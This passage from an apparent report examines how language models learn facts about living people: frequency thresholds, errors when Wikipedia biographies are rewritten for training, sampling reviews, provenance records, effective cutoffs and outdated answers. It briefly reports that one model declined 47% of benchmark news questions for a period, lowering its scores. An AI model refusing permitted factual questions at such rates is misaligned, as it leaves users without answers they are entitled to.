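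Wording can't explain the failures, because each time a biography came up, its sentences appeared in a new order and used newly chosen templates. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the model's accuracy was still near zero. In the capacity study, 1,000 exposures had been enough for a model to reach its capacity. Learning a fact seems to depend on how often it appears relative to everything else, as well as on the total number of times it appears.

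These ratios are far above Wikipedia's usual share of training text, but they don't mean a model learns nothing from Wikipedia. The threshold depends on the size of the model and the number of people, and many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere on the web. Gu and colleagues argue that the threshold applies to each fact separately. They expect sudden jumps to be harder to see in a source as varied as Wikipedia, because some of its facts are easier to learn than others.

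### Where the threshold comes from

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a well-trained model as one that uses limited room in whatever way reduces its prediction errors most. Suppose that the model has room for M bits, which is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Its error on web text falls as M grows:

error on web text = C + A / M^α

C is the error that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. Using one more bit of room for web text reduces the error by about αA / M^(α+1), so each extra bit is worth less in a larger model. Using the bit for a fact about a person instead reduces the error in proportion to f, the frequency with which that fact comes up in training. The fact is worth learning only if its f is the larger of the two, which gives the threshold:

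threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated that α was about 0.283 from the errors of models of different sizes on web text. A model ten times larger should then be able to learn facts that are about 19 times (10^1.283) rarer. They also measured the threshold directly, using 10,000 invented people who appeared with very different frequencies, and got an exponent of 1.152, which lowers the figure to about 14 times.

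For example, suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters can learn a fact only if the fact appears at least 1,000 times per trillion tokens. This threshold is made up, and only the way it changes with model size comes from the study. Suppose also that a famous novelist's year of birth appears 20,000 times per trillion tokens and the novelist Valcombe's appears 30 times.

| Parameters | Threshold (exponent 1.283) | Threshold (exponent 1.152) | Famous novelist, 20,000 | Valcombe, 30 |
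|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | Learned | Not learned |
| 10 billion | 52 | 70 | Learned | Not learned |
| 100 billion | 2.7 | 5.0 | Learned | Learned |

All three models would correctly give the famous novelist's year of birth, but only the largest would correctly give Valcombe's. If hers appeared 60 times instead of 30, whether the middle model also gave it correctly would depend on which exponent was right.

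Developers usually train larger models on more text, which offsets part of the gain. If a developer made both the model and the training text ten times larger, and none of the new text mentioned Valcombe, facts about her would become ten times rarer. The threshold would fall by a factor of 14 to 19, so the net gain would be a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.9.

A model could also learn one fact about her and miss another. Newspapers might mention the former student's claim 90 times per trillion tokens and her denial only 20 times. By the same calculation, the middle model would learn the claim but not the denial. Gu and colleagues tested only simple facts, so this use of the formula goes beyond the evidence, but it shows how a model could give an unfair account of someone even if every page it trained on was accurate.

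Gu and colleagues also tested the formula on existing models with 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views to approximate how often each fact appeared in training. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, as the formula predicts. The evidence is weakest for people like Valcombe, because Mozafari and colleagues found that page views are almost useless for ranking the least-mentioned people. The relationship is also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues used it to estimate the undisclosed size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, their 95% range was 39 billion to 1,313 billion parameters.

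### A test on real biographies

The same group then tested two ways of getting more facts above the threshold without giving biographies a larger share of the training text. They took the first paragraphs of 274,768 real Wikipedia biographies, including 26,746 of writers, and had a language model paraphrase each one ten times. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was 10% biographies, then asked it when each person was born and counted an answer as correct if it had the right year and month.

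The first method discarded a random half of the biographies. Each remaining person then appeared twice as often, and the model learned four times as many facts in total. But the method can fail abruptly. In an earlier test with 1.28 million invented people and a mixing ratio of 0.2, accuracy on the remaining people was about 40% when 56% of people were kept, but only about 1% when 62.5% were kept.

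The second method kept everyone and added a compact line for each person, giving only their name, date of birth and occupation. Because these lines are short, a fact can appear far more often in the same amount of text. The model learned about four times as many facts when the added lines equalled 10% of the length of the original biographies, and 20 times as many when they equalled 30%. Its average score on five general tests fell by less than two percentage points from its level before the extra training, much as it did without the compact lines.

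For living people, the compact lines look like the better choice. Discarding half of the biographies would deny half of the people the benefit of a checked page, and a developer who selected by fame would discard people like Valcombe first. Compact lines could make a model more likely to learn her year of birth and profession. They wouldn't work for the student's claim, which would become misleading if cut down that far.

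### Before a model knows anyone

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found that they learned in three phases. The models first quickly learned which answers were common, such as which universities appeared most often, but not who had attended them. Their performance then stopped improving for a while. After that, they began to learn facts about individuals.

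During the plateau, the model was developing the means to look facts up. According to earlier research that Zucchet and colleagues draw on, the first layers of a model combine the parts of a name, middle layers use the combined name to find what the model has stored about that person, and a late layer picks out the detail needed to continue the sentence. Until the model can do this, training on its errors does little to strengthen the connection between a name and a fact. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns, which control how information passes between words, from a model that had finished its plateau and imposed them on a new model, which then learned without a plateau.

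The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, so a model trained on twice as many people took about twice as long to start learning about any of them. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, which may partly explain why including celebrities in Allen-Zhu and Li's data helped the model with everyone else. But uneven coverage slowed the later phase, because the model took longest to learn about the people mentioned least. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. A developer could try the same with real biographies, starting with the best-documented people and giving the others more weight later.

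Before the plateau ended, the model's predictions about people it had not trained on reflected how common each answer was. When it began to learn facts about individuals, it also became confident in wrong details about people who were not in its training text. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen may have had a similar origin, though the experiment involved much simpler facts and a far smaller model. The experiment's model was less confident about people it had not trained on than about those it had, so it had at least part of the information needed to decline a question.

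When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. The loss was greater with more new people. The privacy group noyb asked for this kind of fine-tuning to correct what ChatGPT said about Holmen. Correcting one man's record might do little harm, but making thousands of corrections at once would be riskier.

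### Small models and invented people

All of these models are small by current standards. Zucchet and colleagues mostly used one with 44 million parameters, and the largest that Gu and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in their larger models, but those training runs were short and included only 10,000 or 20,000 people. They ran one set of tests, on models with 70 million parameters, three times with consistent results, but lacked the resources to repeat all of the others. The 2 bits per parameter and the threshold formula are therefore better guides to how fact learning changes with size than to what a particular commercial model knows.

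Invented people are also simpler than real ones. Each has a unique name, so a model can't confuse two of them, as one model did when it merged two senators called Grundy. Nearly all their details are independent of one another, whereas a real person's name, nationality and career are related, which makes it easier to guess correctly and makes wrong guesses more believable. The invented facts never go out of date, and pages contradict each other only in the experiments on conflicting sources. Even the test on real biographies covered only the year and month of birth. None of these studies tested a model on anything like the dispute over *The Assessor's Daughter*.

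## Can a checked page be rewritten for training without adding errors?

A model learns a fact about a person much better from several wordings than from one repeated wording, but Wikipedia's editors check only the wording on the page. If a developer has a language model write ten new versions of the entry on Nerys Valcombe, the invented novelist, no editor will have checked them. In the published audit closest to this case, about one rewritten document in ten contained an invented fact or a changed meaning. Developers can lower that rate, and for simple facts such as a year of birth they can vary the wording with very little risk.

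A rewrite can add a claim, drop one or change one. Valcombe's entry reports a former student's claim that her novel drew on the student's manuscript, followed by her denial. A rewrite that says "In 2008 Valcombe faced a lawsuit over the novel" adds a lawsuit that isn't in the entry. One that omits the denial is unfair to her, even if every word in it is accurate. One that says "The novel drew on a student's manuscript, though Valcombe denies it" presents the student's claim as fact. All three read well, and someone who hadn't seen the original would have no reason to doubt them.

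### How developers rewrite Wikipedia

The largest published example is Meta's *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model suggest ways to study each article, such as making a timeline or writing quiz questions, and then apply each suggestion to the article. They used the results as training text.

Before further training, a model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 7% of 3,449 questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. Its score was 16% after training on the articles themselves, 26% with paraphrases, 48% with generated questions and answers, and 66% with Active Reading, the method being tested. Paraphrasing stopped helping fairly early, probably because a model can find only so many ways to reword one page.

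The team then applied the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles and generated 1 trillion tokens, or about 167,000 per article. The average English article has roughly 700 words. Volunteers already struggle to check the articles, so they could not check this much generated text.

The instructions for the paraphrases required the model to cover every name, date and place, and included the rule "Do not add additional material". The Active Reading instructions had no such rule. Some of the study methods even encourage additions, because they link a new fact to what the model has already learned. Lin and colleagues measured how varied the generated text was and how many of the test answers it contained, but report no check for factual errors.

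Higher test scores wouldn't reveal an invented detail about something an article leaves out, such as Valcombe's marriage, because the questions are about things the articles mention. Wrong answers are also hard to trace. When the researchers asked one partly trained model who received a certain engineering award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. The mistake could have come from the generated text or from the training.

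Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, took more care over sources. *SYNTH* (2025) describes a training set that starts from 50,000 articles Wikipedia's volunteers chose as the most important. Models turned these into questions with worked answers, editing exercises, conversations and stories. Pleias says every factual statement can be traced to an encyclopaedia article, and it published the source text and the name of the generating model. In some parts of the process, other models judged the results and Pleias discarded the bad ones.

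Tracing a sentence to an article lets readers check the sentence, but doesn't show that the two agree, and Pleias gives no error rate. Some of the text is also deliberately fictional, with models writing stories that use Wikipedia articles as background. This is harmless for a story set in medieval Venice, but a story about a living novelist would mix her real life with invented events. Pleias doesn't mention any special rule for living people.

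*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a more conservative rewrite of Wikipedia by the chip company NVIDIA. After removing references and notes from the English articles, NVIDIA used a model to make the text clearer and better formatted. The description does not mention comparing the new text with the old.

Developers have good reason to keep rewriting text for training. In NVIDIA's own comparison, a model trained on the company's web text averaged 60.1 on ten tests, while models trained on two other collections averaged 57.0 and 53.2. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) cites these figures and gives NVIDIA's rewriting as one likely reason for the difference. Generated text can also help in a single field. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding legal data, including model-written questions about contracts and regulations, raised a smaller model's average score on legal tests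 from 64.6 to 74.7.

Some developers also rewrite ordinary web pages to resemble Wikipedia. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes how a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote Portuguese web pages, including low-quality ones, in four styles, one of them clean and encyclopaedic. This could harm living people, because models tend to favour claims in formal text. An unchecked forum rumour about Valcombe would gain that advantage if a model rewrote it in an encyclopaedic style.

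### How often a rewrite changes a claim

No one appears to have published an error rate for rewritten biographies of living people. The best evidence comes from medicine, where small changes in meaning can matter a great deal, so researchers have looked for them.

In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite French medical text for Doctolib, an online doctor-booking company. They told the model to preserve the meaning strictly and invent no medical facts. Another model then compared 501 rewritten documents with their originals, about a third of which came from French Wikipedia.

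| Problem | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | 9.0% |
| Changed relation, such as between a treatment and a disease | 3.6% |
| Altered negation | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 10.4% |

With a sample of this size, the true total could be from about 8% to 13%. People reviewed the cases the checking model had marked as invented facts. This removes false alarms but doesn't find inventions the model missed, so the real rate may be higher. The audit also found cautious statements that had become confident ones.

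Each of these errors could also occur in a biography. Dropping a negation could turn "prosecutors did not charge her" into "prosecutors charged her", and changing who did what could turn a whistleblower into the offender, as ChatGPT did with Brian Hood.

Some additions are so plausible that a careful reader might accept them. Huang and colleagues present one rewrite as preserving the medical content of the original, a family's account of a newborn in intensive care with "tubes everywhere". The rewrite specifies a breathing tube and lines into the veins, which are likely but aren't mentioned in the original.

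Instructions written for one purpose can also introduce errors when used for another. The model was told to replace personal names and addresses with fictional ones, which protects patients. If a developer used the same instructions on Wikipedia's biographies, the model would attribute Valcombe's career to an invented name, or to a real person who happened to have that name.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) found that small models left out far more than they added when they rewrote hospital notes. A stronger model checked a sample of the rewrites claim by claim. The original notes supported 90% of one model's claims and 97% of another's, but the rewrites kept only 59% and 81% of the original facts, respectively. On long notes, the weaker of the two kept 31%.

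When that model rewrote long notes in pieces of about 150 words, it kept 79% of the facts. The share of supported claims fell from 90% to 87%, because the model often guessed at context that was missing from the piece. Liu and colleagues also found made-up names and dates where the originals had blanks.

Valcombe's entry has fewer than 60 words, so a model could easily rewrite all of it. A rewrite of a politician's 10,000-word article is more likely to lose something. Even in the short entry, the denial is easy to lose because it comes last and a model might treat it as a minor detail.

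### Making rewrites more faithful

Training a rewriting model to stay close to its source can make its rewrites much more faithful. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a small, 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 documents it had not trained on. Only 34.8% of its reformatted texts were faithful to the originals. Training that rewarded quality raised this to 55.0%, and adding a reward for faithfulness raised it to 96.1%.

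Faithful rewrites also seem to make better training text, so even a developer who cares only about test scores has a reason to want them. *RePro* (2025) reports that models trained on the rewritten text did substantially worse when the reward for faithfulness was missing. But even if 96.1% of rewrites are faithful, a set of 275,000 descriptions would include nearly 11,000 unfaithful ones.

Errors are more common when a model writes freely. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model wrote new documents related to real ones rather than rephrasing the originals. A checking model found factual errors in 15.09% of the new documents in a smaller experiment and 8.65% in a larger one. The figure for real documents was 1.81%, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same experiments.

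The harm depends on whether different versions contain the same error. Suppose a model writes ten versions of each page and each version has a 10% chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, about 65% of pages will have at least one bad version. But each false detail would usually appear once, while the true one appeared nine or ten times, and a model trained on these versions is much more likely to learn the detail that appears more often. If the rewriter instead drops the word "claim" every time, all ten versions will make the same accusation against Valcombe. Developers should worry most about repeated errors like this, and they can look for them by comparing the versions of a page with one another as well as with the original.

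Most of these tests used small models, which developers choose because they have so much text to rewrite. Biographies involve much less text. Ten versions of 275,000 short descriptions, at 150 tokens each, come to about 410 million tokens, or 0.04% of what Meta generated. A developer could afford to have one of the best current models write them and a second model compare each version with its source. The error rate would probably be well below 10%, but someone would have to measure it.

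A second model is better suited to checking a rewrite against the original page than to checking whether a chatbot's answer is true. A chatbot and its checker may have learned the same rumour from the web, but a model checking a rewrite has the original page and only has to decide whether the new version matches it. If the page is wrong, the checker will approve a faithful copy of the mistake.

### An older figure that is easy to misread

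*Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (Fan and Gardent, 2022) describes a system that searches the web for information about a person and writes a biography section by section. Human evaluators compared 100 generated sections with the same sections of the real Wikipedia articles. They found that 68% of the information in the generated sections was not in the real ones, and that 71% of the information in the real sections was missing from the generated ones.

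The 68% includes any true facts that were missing from the Wikipedia article, so it is not an error rate. The system worked from other web pages and never saw the article, so it could add a true fact from a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors hadn't included. The reviewers confirmed 17% of the added information in the web pages that the system cited. They found about 56% of all the generated information in neither the article nor the cited pages, though some of it may still have been true.

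The rules for the comparison were also strict. If the system wrote that someone was born in Chicago in 1968 and Wikipedia gave only Chicago, the whole sentence counted as absent from Wikipedia. Only one person reviewed each section. The result roughly shows how poorly systems of the time reproduced a human-written biography, but it can't be compared with the 10.4% for rewritten medical text, because in that case the model was given the original.

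Fan and Gardent advised against using such systems on Wikipedia. They also warned that even an accurate system may bring events a person would rather leave behind back to public attention, because it collects scattered reports into one convenient biography.

### Five ways to describe a living author

A developer who wants to include Valcombe in a training set has five main options.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Coverage | Fairness to the subject |
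|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the page with attribution | The same as the page on that day | Very low | People with a page | Keeps careful wording and denials |
| Paraphrase it closely | Some versions add, drop or change claims | Low | People with a page | May lose a denial or harden a claim |
| State a few sourced facts | High for dates, titles and jobs | Low | Anyone in a reliable database or catalogue | Avoids rumours but can't explain a dispute |
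| Have a person review every description | Highest, though reviewers miss things | High | As many people as the budget allows | Best, especially if the subject can reply |
| Leave the description out | Adds no errors and corrects none | None | Nobody | Good for private people, often bad for public ones |

Copying the page verbatim adds no errors, and attribution can be as simple as keeping the article's title, link and licence with the text. However, the model is then trained on only one wording of the facts, and for a minor novelist there may be very little other text that words them differently.

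Close paraphrase solves that problem but creates the errors described above. English Wikipedia's ban on AI-rewritten articles doesn't apply to developers who rewrite its text elsewhere, but the editors' concern that a model can change a sentence's meaning applies equally there.

A developer can vary the wording of simple facts without a language model. Suppose a person writes ten sentence templates for an author's year of birth, ten for her best-known book and ten for a prize, and a short program fills in the details from a checked record. Choosing one template for each fact gives 1,000 combinations, and reordering the three sentences brings the total to 6,000 versions. Someone has to check only the 30 templates, which work for every author.

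Pleias did something similar when it turned Wikidata into text by rule. Clayoquot and Bayer quote Pleias as saying it did this "without textual synthesis", meaning that no model wrote the sentences. The text was stiff, and each fact had only one wording per language, but the process could not introduce invented events, such as a lawsuit. Errors can still come from the record or from a template that doesn't fit, such as one that says a woman "wrote" a book she only edited.

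Templates can't handle the student's claim, because a fair account needs the claim, its source and the denial together. If the developer leaves the dispute out, the model may still learn about it from newspapers, some of which didn't print the denial. Copying the two sentences from the page word for word would be safer, as would having a person write several versions that each contain all three parts. Writing five versions would take perhaps an hour, which is reasonable because only a small share of authors are in a dispute.

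If the description is left out, the model would still train on reviews, interviews and reports of the dispute that name Valcombe, but not on the one text that an editor had checked. Leaving it out makes sense for someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, about whom there should be nothing to learn. For a published author, it mostly gives whoever else has written about her more influence on what the model learns.

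The best choice is therefore usually a mixture of a copy of the page with attribution, template sentences for simple facts, and human review for anything that could damage a reputation. Paraphrase by a model is worth adding only if the developer has measured how often it changes a claim. A mixture can still be unfair to readers. If Valcombe's prize appears in thousands of versions and the dispute in five, the model may learn about the prize but not the dispute. The developer has to choose these proportions deliberately because none of them is neutral.

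### How much reading is enough

Suppose that a company has 275,000 descriptions, about the size of the collection of real biographies that Gu and colleagues used. Reviewers pick 300 at random, compare each with its source and find no errors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that the rest are correct. If a share p of all the descriptions is wrong, the chance that 300 random ones are all correct is:

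(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, the chance of a clean sample is about 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, the reviewers therefore can't rule out an error rate of just under 1%, which would mean as many as 2,750 wrong descriptions. A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of descriptions read.

At five minutes each, reading 300 descriptions takes 25 hours. Reading 3,000 takes 250 hours and, if all of them are correct, lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%, or 275 wrong descriptions. If the reviewers find three errors among the first 300, the rate could be as high as about 2.6%, or more than 7,000 descriptions. Correcting just those three would make almost no difference, so the company would have to find out what caused them, change the method and take a new sample.

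Reading all 275,000 at five minutes each would take about 23,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 13 people. At $30 an hour, this would cost about $690,000, which is a lot for a volunteer project but very little for a company that trains leading models. Five minutes is enough to compare a short description with a page, but not to check the page's own sources.

Reviewers also miss errors, especially after several hours of reading near-identical text. If 10% of the descriptions contained an error and reviewers caught 80% of them, 5,500 faulty descriptions would remain after a full review. It is therefore better to improve the rewriting first and review afterwards. The company can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the descriptions, as long as it removes the planted errors before training.

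A random sample is also weak evidence about rare but serious cases. Descriptions that mention an accusation can do the most harm, but if they make up 1% of the total, a sample of 300 will include only about three. Even if reviewers found no errors in the sample, they would learn almost nothing about how well the method handles accusations.

The company could instead have people read every description that mentions a crime, a lawsuit, an accusation, a health condition or a family member, and a sample of the rest. If a tenth of the descriptions mentioned one of these, reading that tenth would take about 2,300 hours. A program can find most of these descriptions by searching for certain words, but it should search both the original page and the rewrite, because the model may have dropped an accusation or added one.

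### What to record with each description

A reviewer's approval applies to one text based on one version of a page. If either changes, nobody can tell what the approval covered unless the developer kept a record. Ordinary conversion to plain text makes that record harder to keep because, as Wikimedia Enterprise points out, it discards the date and editor of the latest revision, the licence and the citations. Wikimedia Enterprise's free structured dataset keeps them.

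Wikipedia gives every saved version of a page its own number, so a developer can identify the exact text even after later edits. For Valcombe, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Page and version | "Nerys Valcombe", with the version number |
| Date of that version | 3 March 2026 |
| Licence | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| How the description was made | Templates for three facts, and two sentences copied exactly |
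| Model used, if any | None |
| Sources the reviewer opened | The prize announcement and the 2008 newspaper report |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 14 |
| Date of review | 20 March 2026 |
| Reply from the subject | Gives her year of birth as 1969 |

The record should list the date of the page version separately from the date of the review. A description approved in March may rest on a page from the previous year, and a divorce or a new book could come between the two dates. The record should also list the sources the reviewer opened, because comparing a description with Wikipedia is a much weaker check than reading the newspaper report.

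The published data can identify reviewers by code instead of by name, since people who check descriptions of criminals or politicians may face harassment. But the company needs to know who each code refers to. If a reviewer turns out to have approved descriptions without reading them, someone will have to find and reread every description that person approved.

Licence records are often vague, even in projects that take licences seriously. Clayoquot and Bayer found thousands of entries in Common Corpus whose licence was described only as "Various open licenses", and Wikipedia text whose licence had no version number. Pleias had acknowledged the problem more than six months before, but apparently hadn't fixed it by June 2025.

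The company can keep the record in a separate file, outside the training text, and link it to the description by a number. When Valcombe writes that her birth year is wrong, the company can look up every template sentence that used 1968, along with any paraphrases made from the same version of the page, and correct them together before it trains another model.

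## Does a correction on the page reach the model?

Suppose again that the Wikipedia page of Nerys Valcombe, an invented novelist, includes the false claim that she admitted copying her novel and returned the prize money. After seven months, the Wikimedia Foundation publishes a snapshot of Wikipedia, and a developer trains a model on it. A month later Valcombe complains, and an editor removes the claim. Readers now see the corrected page, but the claim remains in the snapshot, in web archives such as Common Crawl, in copies of the entry on other websites and in the trained model.

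Whether a correction reaches the model depends largely on whether the editor replaced a claim or deleted it. If an editor changes Valcombe's year of birth from 1968 to 1969, a model can learn the new year in place of the old one. But if the editor deletes the sentence about the prize money, newer text doesn't contradict what the model has learned. No page states that Valcombe kept the money, because nobody had any reason to write that.

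### Effective cutoffs

Developers often state a cutoff, the date a model's training text ends. A model's effective cutoff for a source is the date of the version that best matches what the model knows, which can be years before the stated cutoff. Cheng and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024, along with a way to estimate the date without access to the training text.

They took 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the first 512 tokens of each version. Their measure, perplexity, uses the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

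perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of perplexities and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

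They also tried the method on 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The models they tested were trained on web text that ended in 2020, and, as expected, their perplexity rose for articles from early 2020 onwards. The results on Wikipedia were less clear.

| Model | Wikipedia snapshot | Web crawls | Best-matching version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020, used three times | A small amount, up to 2020 | March 2020 |
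| LLaMA | August 2022 | Five, from 2017 to 2020 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Five, from 2019 to 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| OLMo | Early 2023 | Twenty, up to 2023 | Later than RedPajama's |

RedPajama's best match was almost four years older than its snapshot. Cheng and colleagues searched its public training text for Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the documents they found came from versions from before 2023.

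One of the two causes they give is that new crawls contain old pages. A 2023 crawl can contain a copy of a Wikipedia article that another site made in 2016 and never updated. A developer who adds a recent crawl to get fresher text therefore also adds a lot of stale text.

The other cause is that developers' programs for removing duplicates miss many copies. Even some exact duplicates remained in one of RedPajama's crawls. An old version can therefore appear many times, while each article in the official snapshot usually appears once.

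Pythia didn't have this problem because its developers used few web crawls and repeated the snapshot. Cheng and colleagues also tested a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated version of the same text, without the deliberate repeats. The sharp match with March 2020 disappeared, and the best match moved to an earlier date.

Repeating a recent snapshot helps much less when the correction is a deletion. Suppose a training set contains three copies of Valcombe's corrected entry and six old copies from other websites. The model trains on the right year of birth three times and the wrong one six times, so it has at least some chance of learning the right one. But it trains on the false sentence about the prize money six times and never on a denial, because the corrected entry just leaves the sentence out.

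The study is a limited guide to the answers models give. Perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, so a model that predicts a 2019 article best might still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election. The study's models are also old, and outsiders can't repeat the count for the leading laboratories' models because the training text is secret.

### Testing models from the outside

Cheng and colleagues needed the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, choosing questions whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a program to find the dates at which a model's scores dropped sharply.

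OpenAI stated a cutoff of July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's scores dropped on events from September 2023 onward. The scores of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from an average of 1.25 on events before February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 after that. Its stated cutoff was January 2025. Grok 4, from xAI, scored well on events until late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. Asking the models for their cutoffs did not produce reliable dates. Grok 4's answer was a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021.

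Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drops come from separate stages of training, but there are other possible reasons. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains less about recent events than about older ones. Refusals also lowered the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the middle period, compared with 29% of those about the period before it. Whatever the cause, an editor's correction a few months before a model's stated cutoff may have little effect on the model.

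### Answers that name the former office-holder

Researchers often study outdated facts through public offices, because Wikidata records when each holder started and left. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, compiled 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairs and sports coaches. For each change, they compared the probabilities that four open models, with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, gave to the former holder and the newer one.

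All four models favoured the former holder in 53% to 54% of cases. A model with no information about either person would do so about 50% of the time, so the figure mixes missing knowledge with a preference for the past. To separate the two, Hossain and colleagues added a date to the question, such as "As of 2023", and kept only the cases in which the newer holder then got a reasonable probability. This left 28% of the cases for the smallest model and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B.

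In those cases, the models had learned about the newer holder but still favoured the former one 4.1% to 10.3% of the time when the question had no date. Adding a date reversed the preference in 61% to 81% of these. The rate was highest for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour older facts because they have seen them more often, though they didn't test this directly.

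Larger and newer models have a similar problem, at least with places. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed thousands of facts on the same day. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on these changes and found at least 20 that could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reform. When questions about old addresses didn't mention it, 14 of these models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Fable 5.1 usually named the old province and then explained the change, which is much less misleading than naming the old province alone.

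Adding a date to the question again made a large difference, and six of the models then answered every question correctly. Putting today's date in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) worked less well. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. These questions were somewhat unusual because they named a district that no longer existed, so a model could reasonably have taken them to be about the past, unlike a question about who leads a company now.

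Outdated answers can also sound confident. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. One model named Thomas Tuchel as coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Of the answers that named someone who had left the role before the model's cutoff, 31% were more confident than a typical correct answer.

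Elbadry and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, it ranked the changed one higher 80% to 93% of the time, while methods based on the models' confidence or consistency performed close to chance. If a system could look up only 20% of the questions, choosing them with the classifier would catch 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 45% if it checked the model's least confident answers.

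The classifier was less reliable for facts that training text seldom mentioned with a date, so it would probably work worse for Valcombe than for a prime minister. It is also meant to find facts that were once true, and the claim that she returned the prize money was never true.

Consumer chatbots have made the same mistake. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A fifth had major accuracy problems, including invented or outdated information. According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, three of the assistants named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. In an earlier BBC test, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as British prime minister after he had left office, Tech.co's *Study* reports.

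### Training on newer text

A developer about to train a new model can use the latest snapshot with almost no extra work. The new model then shouldn't learn the false sentence about Valcombe from Wikipedia itself. But the old model doesn't change, and people may keep using it for years.

The new model can also still learn the sentence from outdated copies of the article. To prevent this, a developer could search its web crawls for near-copies of Wikipedia articles, much as Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama, and remove the copies. This would take more work for a million biographies than for 5,000 articles, but the developer would need to do it only once per crawl and could start with the pages from which editors have removed something serious. The search would miss a newspaper profile that repeats the claim in different words.

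Continued training, in which a developer trains a finished model further on recent text, costs less than training a new model, but the model may forget older facts. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When to Review*, using old and new versions of 31,729 Wikipedia articles. After they trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the new text alone, its accuracy on questions about new facts rose from 13.1% to 17.0%, but its accuracy on old facts fell from 54.3% to 11.7%. For a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on old facts fell much less, from 50.2% to 43.0%.

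Some of the lowest scores are hard to interpret. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing would get about 25%. The small model may have been failing to give a usable answer as well as forgetting facts.

Mixing in old text reduced how much the models forgot. When Atreya and colleagues chose a fifth of the training examples at random from the old articles, the small model got 25.2% of the questions about old facts right. When they used a schedule that repeated poorly remembered articles sooner, it got 49.0% right, and the larger model got 51.6%, slightly more than it had before the update.

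To prepare the new text, they compared the two versions of each article and kept only the sentences that editors had added or changed. If an editor had only deleted the sentence about Valcombe's prize money, the new text would not reflect the deletion. The old version of her entry could also reappear in the material that protects against forgetting, which would train the model on the false sentence again. A developer who uses this method should first remove from the old text any sentence that editors have since deleted as false.

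### Editing a fact and unlearning a claim

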